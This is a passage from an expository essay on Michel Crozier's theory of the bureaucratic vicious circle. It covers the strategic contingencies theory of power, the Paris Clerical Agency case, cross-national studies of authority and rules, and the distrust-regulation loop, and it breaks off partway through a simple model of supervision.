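- **Coping with uncertainty.** The department spares others the effects of something unpredictable. Merely facing uncertainty brings no power. A sales department whose orders swing wildly gains influence if it can steady them, but not if it passes the swings on to the factory.
- **Centrality.** Many other departments depend on its work, or the organization's main output would soon stop without it.
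- **Difficulty of replacement.** Nobody else inside or outside the organization could easily do the same work.

A "strategic contingency" is something that one department controls and other departments' work depends on. Machine repair in the Monopoly meets all three conditions. The theory also helps explain why the instructions were missing, since a written procedure would have left the mechanics just as central but much easier to replace.

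Hinings, Hickson and colleagues (1974), in *Structural conditions of intraorganizational power*, tested the theory on 28 departments, four in each of seven organizations. Of the conditions they measured, coping with uncertainty was most closely linked to power. It was not usually enough by itself to make a department the most powerful, and the most powerful departments tended to combine it with a central position and work that others could not take over.

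This supports Crozier's idea in settings quite unlike a French state monopoly, but the ranking of the conditions is tentative because the study covered only seven organizations. The study also doesn't show whether departments became powerful by coping with important uncertainties, or whether departments that were already powerful claimed the important problems for themselves and blocked the hiring of anyone who might replace them.

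Later work has been less clear-cut. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, Saunders (1990) used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities to compare the original theory with a modified one. In her version, control of strategic contingencies changes how strongly the other conditions affect power. The results only partly supported this. In a 2007 study listed on ScienceGate, Niv Ahituv and Nava Carmi applied the theory to information and proposed a way to measure the relative power a unit gets from what it knows. Their approach would suit the mechanics, whose advantage was mostly knowledge.

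### Who sets the rules of the game?

Crozier took the idea in another direction in *Actors and Systems* (Crozier and Friedberg, 1980; French edition 1977), which describes organizations as sets of games. Players can choose among strategies, but if they want to stay in the game, their strategy must also keep the cooperation going. The mechanics, for example, could repair a machine slowly, but they could not refuse to repair machines at all. Uncertainty is the basic resource in these games, and those who control the most important uncertainties gain an advantage over the other players.

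Some uncertainties come from technology or markets. Others are artificial and arise from how an organization distributes authority and information. Crozier and Friedberg counted every formal rule as a possible source of artificial uncertainty. The no-smoking rule Gouldner described was one such source, because the foreman could decide whether to enforce it. This complicates the paradox about rules, since a new rule may remove one zone of uncertainty and create another that benefits whoever enforces it.

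The book also considered the alternatives people have outside the organization. Once a Catholic priest could leave the priesthood without suffering for it, his bishop lost much of his power over him. The bishop kept his formal authority but could no longer count on the priest to stay.

Crozier and Friedberg start by assuming that even odd behavior makes sense to the person involved. In six Paris insurance companies, studied between 1956 and 1958, high-ranking policy writers tended to find their work interesting but complain about their situation. Junior staff tended to complain about their work but not their situation. Crozier and Friedberg read both attitudes as bargaining. The policy writers used the importance of their work to ask for better conditions, and the junior staff used their loyalty to ask for better work. This is plausible, but a clever interpreter could have explained the opposite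 answers just as well. Crozier and Friedberg tried to guard against this by predicting what people would do if a hypothesis were right, then looking for behavior that did not fit.

A more fundamental objection is that the strategic contingencies theory takes the rules of the game as given. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argued that the theory had not answered an earlier complaint that such models neglect how power works in organizations. Control of an uncertainty brings power only under rules that somebody made. In the Monopoly, a breakdown mattered to an operator because head office and the unions had agreed on the output norms and the seniority system. She depended on a mechanic because her job did not include repairs. Anyone able to change those rules could have reduced the mechanics' power without changing the machines.

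Crozier and Friedberg rejected the idea that power within organizations comes from a larger system of domination, a view they associated with Clegg's *Power, Rule, and Domination* (1975). They held that bargaining and influence are part of every social relationship, so abolishing a hierarchy would not remove them. This accounts well for the mechanics, who had more power than their rank gave them, but it explains less well why the women at the machines never got the chance to learn repairs.

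The two positions differ over how much of an uncertainty is technical. Crozier and Friedberg conceded in a footnote that even technical constraints can be human creations in the long run. Mathilde Bourrier later used their approach to compare maintenance at two nuclear power plants, including how each handled written procedures and contacts between maintenance staff and the people running the plant. Maintenance is inherently uncertain at any nuclear plant, yet the two plants organized it differently. People therefore have some choice in how to organize the work, and those who make that choice help decide who depends on whom.

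## How impersonal rules, centralization and isolated ranks sustain one another

The mechanics in the tobacco factories had power because rules settled almost everything except their own work. Crozier thought that resentment of such power helps bring about more rules. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, he linked this kind of private power to three other elements he had found in both of his case studies, the tobacco factories and the Clerical Agency in Paris. These elements were impersonal rules, centralized decisions, and ranks closed off from one another.

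### A Paris office with 4,500 staff

The Agency belonged to a French ministry and carried out simple financial transactions for the public. It employed about 4,500 people, mostly women, and its business was growing about ten percent a year. Crozier studied it in 1954, interviewing a sample of the clerks and 31 section heads. According to the French review La Vie des idées, his surveys covered every level of an organization because he believed that managers are not the only people with some freedom to act. He compared what different ranks and departments told him in order to work out the ground rules they all followed.

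The clerks worked in teams of four. One checked whether a customer's request could go ahead, another typed the documents on a heavy accounting machine, a third checked the amounts, and the last entered them in the day's accounts. Each team had its own customers and had to deal with their requests the same day, staying late if necessary. About a hundred clerks in two shifts formed a section, and ten sections formed a division.

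Customers got fast and reliable service, but the clerks were much less content. Six in ten gave consistently unfavorable answers about the Agency, and only one in seven was clearly positive. In most organizations, opinions fall in the first years and then recover as people settle in, but at the Agency they kept falling, and clerks with more than ten years' service were almost unanimously negative.

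Crozier called this a pilot study and admitted that he had examined the supervisors' attitudes only very superficially, although much of his argument concerns supervisors. He regarded a case study as an example of how a system can work, not as proof of a law, and as directly valid only for the organization studied.

### From fixed rules to distant decisions

The first element is the reach of the impersonal rules. At the Agency, they prescribed every operation and the order of the steps. Other rules governed careers, as they did in most of the French civil service below the top executives. A competitive examination decided who moved from one main category to the next, and seniority decided postings, transfers and promotion within a category. The examinations tested general education unrelated to the Agency's work, and examiners ignored a candidate's personality and past work.

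This left supervisors little to decide. They did not set the workload, which depended on how many requests a team's customers sent in. An overworked clerk could not blame her supervisor, who could also do little to reward or punish her. Crozier wrote that such an employee is in a sense as independent as someone who doesn't work for a salary.

But rules cannot cover everything, so somebody has to interpret them, grant exceptions and write new ones. If section heads did this, their clerks would depend on their favor again. An organization that wants impersonal decisions therefore gives them to people who don't have to face those affected. Impersonal rules thus lead to the second element, centralization. At the Agency, the head of a thousand-person division decided whether a clerk could take time off for a funeral and whether she deserved a reprimand for making too many mistakes.

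The division head had no direct knowledge of the matters he decided. He relied for information on his ten section heads, who could not make the decisions themselves. They were competing for the same scarce resources, and Crozier found that all of them slanted their reports. A division head who cultivated informants of his own soon faced accusations of favoritism. Without reliable information, his safest course was to follow a rule or a precedent, even when it suited the case badly.

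The arrangement also affected whom people resented. Only about a quarter of the clerks complained about their immediate supervisors, and even these critics were mostly calm and fair-minded. When asked about the division heads, 28 percent of the clerks made fierce remarks, and several said they were afraid of them. Another 40 percent declined to answer because they had never had contact with one. The section heads blamed the ministry and did not criticize the division heads.

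Clerks at the Agency thus regularly directed their anger at their section head's superior rather than at the section head. A section head could stay on good terms with his clerks by blaming every unpopular decision on his superior, and the excuse was believable because the superior usually had made the decision. Even so, only 12 percent of the clerks said they had complete confidence in their immediate supervisors, and 44 percent thought it hard to know whether these men really defended them.

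### Ranks that keep to themselves

When superiors cannot favor anyone and subordinates cannot bargain with them, people in different ranks have little reason to deal with one another. This isolation of ranks is Crozier's third element. At the Agency, examinations kept the ranks apart, as did the fact that men held nearly all the supervisory posts. In such a system, a person can improve his position mainly through gains made by his whole rank. His equals become the only group between him and the organization, and they can make life hard for a colleague who acts independently.

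The supervisors' careers show how this works. A future section head spent at least twelve years as an assistant inspector, doing dull work that gave him no chance to prove himself. His promotion to inspector depended on seniority, whatever his superiors thought of him. Many assistant inspectors put their energy into sports, painting, writing or the union, and took even less interest in the Agency's aims than the clerks did. By the time they ran a section, they had learned to avoid responsibility and to watch their colleagues for any special arrangement with management. Management gave them little reason to side with it. When the workrooms were being modernized and the section heads asked for small glass offices, management refused and told them they were not so different from their clerks.

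The clerks fit the model less well. Forty percent said they had no friends at the Agency, and another 40 percent had some but preferred to make friends elsewhere. Circles of friends can hardly have enforced a common line among people so isolated. Crozier answered that the pressure came from large job categories, which demanded equal treatment for all their members. His better evidence of pressure from equals comes from the Industrial Monopoly, where the mechanics publicly defended an official view that some of them had doubted in private.

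The fourth element is the private power that people gain where the rules leave something undecided. Crozier's main example is the mechanics, but the Agency had milder ones. The clerk who began each team's work set its pace and decided which requests to accept. Her colleagues treated her as their leader, although she had no title or extra pay. Management repeatedly recommended that team members rotate their jobs, but she would give hers up only to relieve the woman at the heavy machine. Among the supervisors, seniority did not decide a few of the highest promotions, so ambitious section heads used their time outside work to look for patrons in senior management. This caused much quiet hostility among their colleagues.

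### How the loop closes

Privileges are especially irritating in an organization that treats everyone else alike, and the obvious remedy is to make another decision impersonal. In the tax office, clerks who suspect the translator of serving her friends first might ask head office to set the order of translations. An official who has never seen the files would then decide which are urgent. The clerks would depend on this distant official instead of a difficult colleague, and anyone who knew how to get a file marked urgent would have a new advantage to trade. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, Crozier called resentment of such privileges a very powerful secondary drive toward more centralization and impersonality.

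Poor results add to the same demand. The Agency was caught in a circle in which heavy pressure lowered morale and unhappy clerks left. Their replacements were slower, so everyone's workload grew and the pressure rose again. Clerks had been there only three and a half years on average. Crozier found that sections with a larger share of clerks with more than five years' service tended to have higher output.

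That match could also mean that the easier sections kept their staff longer. But the Agency set up new sections every year and took experienced clerks from the old ones to run them, and the number of stable, productive sections kept falling. This makes it more likely that losing experienced clerks reduced output.

People in the Paris office understood that they could not keep up while so many clerks were leaving, but the ministry saw only the statistics. Output was lower in Paris than in the smaller provincial offices. Officials attributed this to the Paris office's size, and they used the same figures to distribute staff. The office's requests for more people therefore looked weak partly because it had lost so many experienced clerks.

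The ministry also misunderstood a strike. In the year before the interviews, more than half of the Paris staff had stayed out until the end of a public-service strike that lasted over a month. Officials regarded the strikers as hotheads misled by union agitators. Crozier asked the section heads to rate the clerks in his sample, and found that the clerks they rated highest had been the most likely to stay out until the end.

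| Section head's rating of the clerk | Stayed on strike until the end |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 67% |
| Good | 35% |
| Mediocre | 20% |

The section heads could have told the ministry who the strikers were, but they had few reasons to volunteer it.

Crozier defined a bureaucratic organization as one that "cannot correct its behavior by learning from its errors", and the Agency fitted this definition. An error persists if nobody with authority hears of it, or if acting on it would upset the balance between the ranks. Officials add detail to a failed rule because dropping it would give somebody discretion again. At the Agency, according to Crozier, added rules could ease a difficulty for a time, but they were likely to reduce some privilege of the middle ranks. Management therefore had to impose them from above, which strengthened centralization.

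This definition does not depend on the number of rules, so a heavily regulated office might not be bureaucratic in Crozier's sense if it revised its rules when they failed. The definition is harder to apply when an organization learns from some errors and not from others. The Agency checked every transaction twice and balanced its accounts daily, so it usually caught a wrong amount within hours, but it went for years without correcting the way it distributed and trained its staff.

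### What people gain from a system that works badly

*Michel Crozier's Long March* traces the influence of Gouldner, March and Simon on Crozier's book, but Crozier disagreed with them about why people behave as they do. AcaWiki's *The bureaucratic phenomenon* quotes his complaint that the classical theorists had treated workers as hands, and that the human relations school, which stressed feelings and group ties, had added only a heart. Crozier added a head, which leaves a person "free to play his own game".

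Merton's official and Gouldner's workers mostly react to pressure, while Crozier's employees also use the system's failures to their advantage, which helps keep the vicious circle going. A group that faces angry customers and poor results can cite both as proof that it needs more staff, more protection or a clearer monopoly over its work. It fights centralization to protect its own rigid rules and has little interest in helping the organization adapt.

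Crozier also extended Gouldner's circle of rules and close supervision beyond foremen and workers. He found it at every level of the Agency, because a supervisor who loses his bargaining power has no better way to manage his subordinates than rules and checks, and his own superior is in the same position.

Crozier differs from Merton most clearly on ritualism, the habit of following procedures while ignoring their purpose. He did not deny that training can produce it, but he thought it also benefits the groups that practice it. A group that treats its own small task as an end in itself can claim that the whole organization depends on that task. Insisting on every detail of the procedure also sets the group apart and holds its members together. Ritualism therefore helps people who advance with their group, but it would hurt someone whose career depended on joining other groups and showing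 an understanding of their aims.

If Crozier is right, people should change their behavior when their position changes, even though their training stays the same. He gave an example from the offices of the French prefects, the appointed governors who run provincial administration. Petty officials there applied the rules jealously and posed as rebels against the prefect, whose exceptions to the rules undermined them in front of the public. When one of them was promoted to a middle rank, he stopped rebelling and became humble and submissive. If years of discipline had made his earlier behavior a habit, it should have outlasted the promotion. But Crozier did not count cases, and the officials who were promoted may already have been the least rebellious.

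The shop supervisors at the Monopoly also fit Merton's account poorly. They worked under some of the strictest rules in Crozier's studies, yet most of them were not ritualists. They had little power left to defend, and they cared about their work as little as possible. Crozier called this response retreatism, a term he took from Merton, and considered it as important as ritualism in such organizations. Retreatism makes sense for people who cannot influence decisions and will not be punished for doing only what the rules require.

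### Why subordinates want the rules

Rules that constrain a clerk also constrain her supervisor. To show how much this mattered at the Agency, Crozier imagined two opposite reforms. In one, section heads would take over most of the division heads' powers. They would gain the freedom they had been asking for, but they would have to compete with one another and answer to their clerks for unpopular decisions. The clerks would get quicker answers to their requests, but from a man who sat in the same room and could favor whomever he liked.

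The other reform gave each division head a staff of experts who could tell him directly what was happening in the sections. The section heads would call this spying. The division heads might not welcome it either, because they could no longer use poor information as an excuse with their own superiors. Crozier concluded that people at every level complained about the system and would resist most ways of changing it.

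Crozier had no way to test these predictions at the Agency, but his interviews support part of the argument. The clerks told him that they valued independence most about working for the state. One long-serving clerk, otherwise very hostile to the administration, said she wouldn't want another job because she would be afraid of being at the mercy of a boss. Crozier thought this fear of face-to-face authority was especially strong in France.

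Subordinates may hesitate to take part in decisions even when managers invite them to. *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* cites an experiment at the American insurance company Prudential, where a program that gave employees more say caused serious friction within their groups. Crozier had also found, when he compared forty work groups in six insurance companies, that people in the groups that ran themselves had trouble getting along. A person who takes part in a decision has to accept pressure from the other participants and some of the blame if it turns out badly, whereas someone who only follows a rule can do the job well, badly or indifferently without explaining himself to anyone.

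Crozier thought this was usually quite a good bargain, given what people wanted and their alternatives. But it harmed the employees as well as the organization. People whom the rules protect from failure cannot easily tell whether they have achieved anything. They come to depend on what their colleagues think of them, and spend their energy on small quarrels over status.

The clerks were not necessarily satisfied with the rules they had. They disliked the workload, the shabby rooms and the slow decisions, but they may have accepted these because nobody offered them protection from favoritism any other way. A right of appeal against a supervisor's decision, for instance, might have protected them with fewer of these drawbacks, but neither of the reforms that Crozier imagined included such a right.

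### Long routine, short crisis

An organization that cannot correct itself gradually still has to change when its customers, technology or staff change. Crozier argued that it does so through crises. Those who first notice a problem lack the authority to experiment, and those with the authority hear about it late. Even then they wait until the trouble is serious enough to justify a reform, because changing only one office would make it different from the others. They then apply the reform everywhere, including places that never had the problem. Long periods of routine therefore alternate with short periods of upheaval.

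The Agency regularly had small crises. In quiet weeks, supervisors mostly filled in their own statistics and left the clerks alone. When seasonal work piled up, there were no reserve staff because every clerk belonged to a team with its own customers. Supervisors suddenly had to make decisions themselves and get people to obey, amid exhausting nervous tension. Clerks saw personal authority mainly at its worst, which gave them another reason to prefer rules once the rush was over.

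Larger crises suspend the rules. At the Liberation of France in 1944, a major reshuffle let many of the Agency's employees move into the next higher category without an examination. Management then restored the examination rule and allowed no more exceptions. Crozier thought that such episodes also create a demand for strong reformers. He described the reformer as more a lawgiver than an inventor, someone who puts everyone back in their proper place. Even where such reformers rarely appear, people keep preparing their defenses in case one does.

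Older French ministries had tried to control this process by drawing reformers from the *grands corps*, small elite bodies of senior civil servants with their own recruitment and careers. Because the reformers did not belong to the offices they reformed, the staff could put less pressure on them, and the reformers' prestige and impartiality made their authority easier to accept.

A crisis can leave an organization more centralized than before. While the rules stay the same, groups build local privileges around them, as the mechanics did. A general reform lets senior managers abolish many of these privileges at once and replace them with uniform rules, which the same managers will interpret. The reform may solve the problem that prompted it and still move decisions further from the work. Crozier claimed only that this happens "very often", and his two cases are weak evidence for it. Confirming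 it would require comparing who made particular decisions before and after a series of reforms.

The one major reform Crozier could observe at the Agency failed. The ministry wanted to combine sections in groups of four so that they could share auxiliary work and keep some staff in reserve for busy periods. The plan made technical sense and might have eased the pressure on the clerks. But the administrator in charge came from the ministry, had no contact with the Paris office and kept his distance from its supervisors, who joined the unions in opposing him. Crozier thought this distance was typical of a ministry that expected its own staff to think and everyone else to carry out orders. The distance may also be the simplest explanation of the failure, since a reformer who had consulted the section heads might have won some of them over. A second attempt two years later did no better. Five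 years after the first, nothing had been settled, and a much more radical reorganization was on the way.

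## Whether the vicious circle is French or general

Crozier found the vicious circle in two organizations, both French. He thought that any organization can lose the ability to correct its errors, but that French ones lose it in a particular way because of how French people feel about authority. *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* calls the fear of depending on another person a "contingent cultural trait". A society without this fear could still have rigid organizations, but they would be rigid in some other way.

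Whether the vicious circle is French or general matters to a reformer. If Paris clerks want rules because they fear a boss in the same room, giving section heads more power will alarm them. The same reform might work where clerks don't mind such a boss.

### Absolute authority at a safe distance

Crozier started from an apparent conflict in French attitudes. He thought French people find it hard to take orders face to face, but also regard authority as absolute and believe that no joint undertaking can succeed without it. He saw this as a remnant of the old monarchy, when the king ruled by his *bon plaisir*, or arbitrary will.

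The second attitude helps to explain the first. An employee who thinks a boss's authority covers only the job can argue with him and then go home. If she thinks it has no limits, she has good reason to keep him at a distance. Under impersonal rules and centralized decisions, the people who hold authority never meet the people who obey it, so she can keep that distance while authority remains absolute in principle. Each employee even has a little *bon plaisir* of her own, since nobody interferes with how she does her small task.

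Crozier looked for the same attitudes outside offices. In one French village, when someone took the initiative, neighbors soon accused them of wanting to give orders. The American sociologist Jesse Pitts described a "delinquent community" among French schoolchildren, who cover for one another against the teacher but resent any classmate who tries to lead. Crozier recognized both habits in the clerks and mechanics he had interviewed.

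Crozier also drew on Alexis de Tocqueville's history of the French monarchy. In one town, Tocqueville found an uproar over whether the local court or the town's own officials should receive holy water first. The regional high court hesitated, so the king took the question to his council and decided it himself. Royal taxes gave people a reason to spy on their neighbors and report their growing wealth, and the government distrusted any association that it did not run.

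Tocqueville's examples suggest that the government had taught people to distrust one another. Crozier accepted this and thought that centralized administration had kept the French attitude to authority alive. The attitude in turn made centralization acceptable, so in his argument culture is both a cause and an effect of centralization. He called the argument a working hypothesis and regretted that so few researchers had studied authority in this way.

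### Schools, politics and business

Crozier found the pattern in other French institutions, starting with the schools. Under Napoleon III, an education minister boasted that he could look at his watch and say which page of Virgil every class at a certain level was studying. Crozier also saw a gulf between teacher and pupil like the one between bureaucratic ranks. Lessons had little to do with practical life, and the schools cared more about selecting a small elite than about educating everyone else. He thought the schools passed the pattern on, because children learned there how to deal with authority.

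In industrial relations, unions and employers avoided bargaining face to face and turned to the state, which could settle matters by a general rule. In politics, leaders with great formal powers achieved little until a crisis brought down the government, and the largest changes required a new regime. Crozier's chapter on business describes family owners who guarded their independence and preferred a secure position to rapid growth.

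Crozier estimated that French productivity per head had grown by 2 to 3 percent a year over the long run, about as fast as in the rest of Western Europe, so he did not conclude that France was stagnant. He thought the French did best at two extremes: individual work in science and technology, where a person controls his own effort, and routine services such as the railways and the post, which suit fixed rules.

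These parallels may have a cause other than shared culture. Napoleon created both the prefects and the state secondary schools, which may be why the two systems are alike. Crozier also chose his examples after he had formed his theory. Comparisons with other countries are a better test, but for these he relied mainly on other people's research.

### Soviet suspicion and American procedure

Crozier's account of the Soviet Union relied on Western observers and interviews with refugees. Soviet superiors could intervene freely in their subordinates' affairs. The subordinates accepted this as normal and found protection in close, trusting groups of colleagues.

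Planners set targets that people could not reach with the means they had. To come close, colleagues made illegal or half-legal arrangements with one another, which left them at their superiors' mercy. The superiors knew that nobody could meet the targets without disobeying orders, so they trusted no one. They sent inspectors, and then others to check the inspectors. This pressure made employees depend even more on colleagues who would help them hide what they were doing.

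This circle also produces bad information and more control, although it doesn't involve isolated individuals or a fear of face-to-face authority. If Crozier described it correctly, a vicious circle does not require the French attitudes.

Crozier thought that American organizations rely on specialized authority and legal safeguards. One of his sources was Stephen Richardson, a British-born social psychologist who had compared a British cargo ship with an American one. The British sailors deferred to their officers and their ship needed few written rules, whereas the American sailors did not defer and their ship had many. But most of the American rules set out how to settle disputes rather than how to do the work, and an officer kept full discretion within his own specialty.

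Local government showed a similar contrast. The French prefect coordinated nearly everything in his area, and most communes depended on outside money because their own revenue covered only 10 to 20 percent of their spending. An American county had separate school boards, tax assessors, councils and sheriffs, many of them elected. Citizens could more easily start something or take part in a decision, but coordinating so many authorities required complicated procedures, which anyone acting in bad faith could use to block other people for years. Crozier thought the American system somewhat more open to change than the French one, though it also had trouble correcting its errors. He also remarked that Merton's account of ritualism fitted America better than France.

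### What survey scores add

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede supplied the kind of international data that Crozier had lacked. For *Culture's Consequences* (1980), he analyzed questionnaires that IBM employees in 40 countries had answered between 1967 and 1973. The employees worked for the same company in similar jobs, so he attributed differences between the countries' average answers to national culture.

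Power distance is the extent to which people with little power expect and accept that others have more. Hofstede calculated it from how often employees were afraid to disagree with their managers, how they thought their own boss made decisions, and what kind of boss they preferred. Uncertainty avoidance is the extent to which people feel threatened by unclear situations. He calculated it from stress at work, plans to stay with the company, and agreement that nobody should break a company rule, even to help the company.

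| Country | Power distance | Uncertainty avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| France | 68 | 86 |
| United States | 40 | 46 |
| Netherlands | 38 | 53 |
| West Germany | 35 | 65 |
| Britain | 35 | 35 |

France scores highest of the five countries on both scales, as one would expect if its people wanted both strong authority and fixed rules. West Germany combines a fairly strong wish for rules with much less distance between subordinates and their bosses.

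Hofstede also reported an exercise by Owen James Stevens, who taught at INSEAD, a business school near Paris. Stevens asked students to diagnose a conflict between two department heads. Most of the French wanted the heads' common superior to settle it and issue orders for similar cases in future. The Germans tended to blame a lack of clear procedures and wanted them written. The British saw a problem between two people and suggested training them to get along. The French and German students both proposed more control, but only the French referred the decision to a superior.

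These were students discussing a case rather than managers running a company. The survey scores have weaknesses too. In 2002, Brendan McSweeney objected that some employees of one company cannot represent a whole nation, and that their answers do not prove that culture causes behavior. The power distance score also fits Crozier's theory imperfectly, because it is supposed to measure acceptance of unequal power, whereas his clerks would go to great lengths to avoid a powerful boss. And people may plan to stay with an employer because they have few alternatives in the labor market, regardless of how they feel about uncertainty.

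### Matched factories and the role of training

Marc Maurice, Arndt Sorge and Malcolm Warner studied how factories were organized instead of what employees said. In a 1980 article, they compared a small number of French, West German and British factories, matched for factors such as size and technology. The French factories had taller hierarchies and more supervisory and office staff in proportion to workers than the German ones. The British factories came in between.

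They attributed the difference to training and careers. Many German workers had completed an apprenticeship, and German foremen had technical qualifications, so they could plan their work and solve many problems on the shop floor. French workers more often learned one employer's jobs and rose by seniority, so French factories gave more of the planning and technical work to separate staff and needed more people to supervise and coordinate.

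This suggests another view of Crozier's tobacco factories, where the women at the machines depended on the mechanics partly because nobody had taught them to do repairs. If training is the cause, a country could reduce this kind of dependence without changing how its people feel about authority. But the two explanations overlap, since Crozier thought that schools taught those feelings. A few factories are too little evidence to tell how much each contributes, but they show that technology alone does not determine how many bosses a factory has.

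### Trades, contracts and private notebooks

The French researcher Philippe d'Iribarne kept culture as an explanation but defined it differently. For *La logique de l'honneur* (1989), he studied three aluminum plants that used similar technology, one each in France, the United States and the Netherlands. The Americans thought of work as a fair exchange between equals, with clear duties that each person had to answer for. The Dutch put more weight on consultation and agreement. The French judged what they owed by the traditions and rank of their trade.

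D'Iribarne (2005), in *Analyse stratégique et culture*, repeats his earlier conclusion that centralization, the power of the boss and the distance between ranks all varied widely within France. This counts against a simple version of Crozier's thesis. He argued that French workplaces had in common the way people understood their duties.

In his article, he disagrees with Bourrier, who studied two nuclear plants in France and two in the United States. She found no consistent difference between the two countries and explained the differences among the plants by how each distributed power and resources. At Diablo Canyon in California, relations were tense, and workers protected themselves by doing exactly what their detailed job descriptions required. At North Anna in Virginia, the union cooperated with management and workers helped to write the procedures.

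D'Iribarne reread her evidence and noticed that workers at both American plants took the written rules seriously, and changed a rule when they wanted to work differently. At Bugey in France, foremen kept the "real figures" in private notebooks and quietly adjusted the official procedures, while the computer records stayed as they were. At Nogent, managers had reorganized the work to break with such habits. One employee there, a boilermaker, complained that his new duties broke his employment contract because they had nothing to do with his skills.

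The notebooks are relevant to the vicious circle, though neither researcher studied them for that reason. A foreman who privately corrects a bad figure keeps the plant running, but he hides the error from the people who could correct the procedure. Head office may then base its next rule on incorrect records. At North Anna, a correction was more likely to end up in the procedure.

With only four plants, other explanations are possible. The two French plants had the same employer, Électricité de France, so their similarities may have come from the company more than from the country. D'Iribarne answered that he had seen the same attachment to a trade in the aluminum plant, and that it was also present in Crozier's tobacco factories. But he was interpreting quotations that Bourrier had selected, and she had already translated the American ones into French.

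### A loop between distrust and regulation

Economists have modeled a similar loop between citizens and the state. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) began by observing that countries with less trust tend to have more regulation. They reported that the pattern holds for trust in other people, companies and political institutions, and for regulation of products, jobs and court procedures.

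In their model, people first decide whether to acquire civic habits. Those who do become more productive and do less harm to others when they run a business, for example by polluting less. The community then decides how much to regulate, and regulates heavily if it expects many harmful businesses. But officials come from the same population, so where few people are civic, many officials take bribes. This makes civic habits less rewarding, because an honest person may be unable to open a business, and so fewer people acquire them.

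Suppose towns require building permits once people expect more than three builders in ten to cut corners. A town that expects two in ten requires no permits, so honest builders do well and cheating becomes rarer. A town that expects four in ten introduces permits, which its officials sell for bribes, so honest builders do less well and cheating spreads. Each town settles into a stable outcome that confirms what its people expected. The first ends up with more trust and fewer rules than the second, even if the towns differed at the start only in what people expected of one another.

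The model also implies that people in low-trust countries will want more government intervention even though they know the government is corrupt. They may prefer a corrupt inspector to none, much as Crozier's clerks preferred slow decisions to a powerful boss nearby.

Evidence for the first half of the loop is fairly good, because surveys of individuals link distrust to support for state control. It is harder to show that regulation prevents people from learning to trust. Aghion and colleagues found that demand for state control rose and trust fell during the transition from socialism, which removed many controls from countries where trust was already low. Their model predicts this in the short run, since deregulation frees dishonest people to do business. But many people also lost jobs and savings in those years, which could have had the same effect. The correlation across countries is also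 inconclusive, because a long history of bad government could produce both distrust and heavy regulation.

In *Trust, Regulation and Market Failures* (2012), Paolo Pinotti argued that low trust explains much of the association between strict rules on starting a business and poor economic outcomes. This strengthens the case that distrust leads to regulation, but makes the rules themselves look less harmful. In a 2011 article, Aghion, Algan and Cahuc applied the idea to minimum wages. They argued that where unions and employers distrust each other, the state sets wages, so the two sides never find out whether they could have negotiated. Crozier had described French industrial relations in much the same way.

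Distrust does not explain every kind of large government, however. In *Trust and the Welfare State* (2016), Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Marc Sangnier found that generous welfare states can have support at both high and low levels of trust. Some people want benefits that others will pay for, and some are willing to pay high taxes if they trust their fellow citizens not to cheat. A country's number of rules or level of public spending is therefore a poor measure of this loop.

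### What readers objected to, and what Crozier said later

Crozier's first readers disagreed about the cultural argument along national lines. *Genesis of an American Image* (Berry, 1994) records a 1994 discussion in Paris at which Crozier recalled that American specialists on France had loved the idea that the French fear face-to-face dealings. French readers "completely rejected" it and valued the book as a study of their administration. Crozier's students at Harvard, where he taught from 1967 to 1970, told him the pattern was universal and wrote papers on American organizations to prove it.

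The students had a point, but rigid American organizations are evidence only that rigidity is general, which Crozier had already said in 1964. To refute his cultural claim, the students would have had to find American offices where people kept authority at a distance for the same reasons his clerks did.

Crozier nevertheless moved closer to their view. At the Paris meeting, the sociologist Jean Padioleau remarked that Crozier had disowned the part of his book about France, and Crozier did not address this in his reply. In a passage from the same year, quoted by d'Iribarne, Crozier said he had resisted the "culturalist temptation" but still partly followed that line of research. He wrote that people draw on the cultural patterns they have learned and invent new ones when the old ones work too badly. In *La crise bureaucratique*, Crozier (1980) had already described a bureaucratic crisis in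 democratic industrial societies generally.

Musselin (2024), in *Michel Crozier*, a portrait of the sociologist, attributes the fear of confrontation to the system people work in rather than to their psychology. On this view, a clerk avoids her boss because confrontation would work against her interests in that organization, and she would behave differently under other rules. This interpretation fits Crozier's later work better than his remarks about *bon plaisir*.

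### Which parts vary from country to country

Failures lead to more control in all three countries Crozier described. This is weaker evidence that the circle is general than it seems, because he called any organization bureaucratic if it could not learn from its errors, whatever the reason. Studies that did not start from his definition provide better evidence. In one, American airport officers who hid from cameras said that their managers responded by watching them more closely.

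Their case also shows that the circles are only loosely tied to particular countries. Crozier's Soviet pattern consists of hidden conduct, suspicion and more inspection, and all three appear here in an American agency. His three patterns may work better as descriptions of arrangements that can arise anywhere, though some are more common in certain countries.

How people protect themselves does seem to vary, and this affects which control comes next. People who rely on equal treatment under the rules will press for another rule when someone gains a privilege. If they rely on trusted colleagues to hide what they do, superiors are more likely to add inspectors. If they rely on legal rights, disputes add procedures and appeals. The factory studies suggest that training affects how many supervisors an organization needs. Evidence from the nuclear plants suggests that staff in some places correct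 a bad rule openly, while staff elsewhere work around it.

Crozier's best-known cultural claim, that the French fear face-to-face authority, has the least direct evidence. His clerks had secure jobs, strict seniority rules and bosses with little power to reward them, and any of these might have made distant authority attractive. To find out how much of this preference is French, a researcher would have to compare them with clerks in other countries who had the same security and the same kind of boss.

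## When the feedback escalates, settles or corrects itself

Crozier asked why Merton's circle does not get steadily worse, and the question still needs a fuller answer. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, he excused Merton for not addressing it, because Merton had only wanted to show that Weber's ideal type contained a good deal of inefficiency.

Crozier thought that organizations had, if anything, become less harsh over time. Two centuries earlier, armies drilled recruits painfully, mill overseers ruled by something close to brute force, and leaving an organization could count as treason. By the 1960s, employers demanded less conformity and enforced it more mildly. People arrived from school already able to fit in, and managers could better predict what they would do. Crozier had no measurements for this, but if he was right, the circles he described have not made organizations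 steadily harsher.

### A small model of supervision

No study supplied the numbers in the following illustration, which only shows how differently one loop can behave. An office has a target, T, of 100 forms a day. Without supervision, its clerks process 80, a figure called p. Each month, the manager compares their actual performance, P, with the target and sets the next month's supervision, S, in hours a week:

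*next month's S = b(T − P)*

The number b shows how strongly the manager reacts. If b is 0.5, a shortfall of 20 forms leads to 10 hours of supervision.

Each hour of supervision compels some extra effort, d, from clerks who would otherwise do less. It also destroys some willing effort, c, among clerks who resent it. Performance is therefore:

*P = p − (c − d)S*

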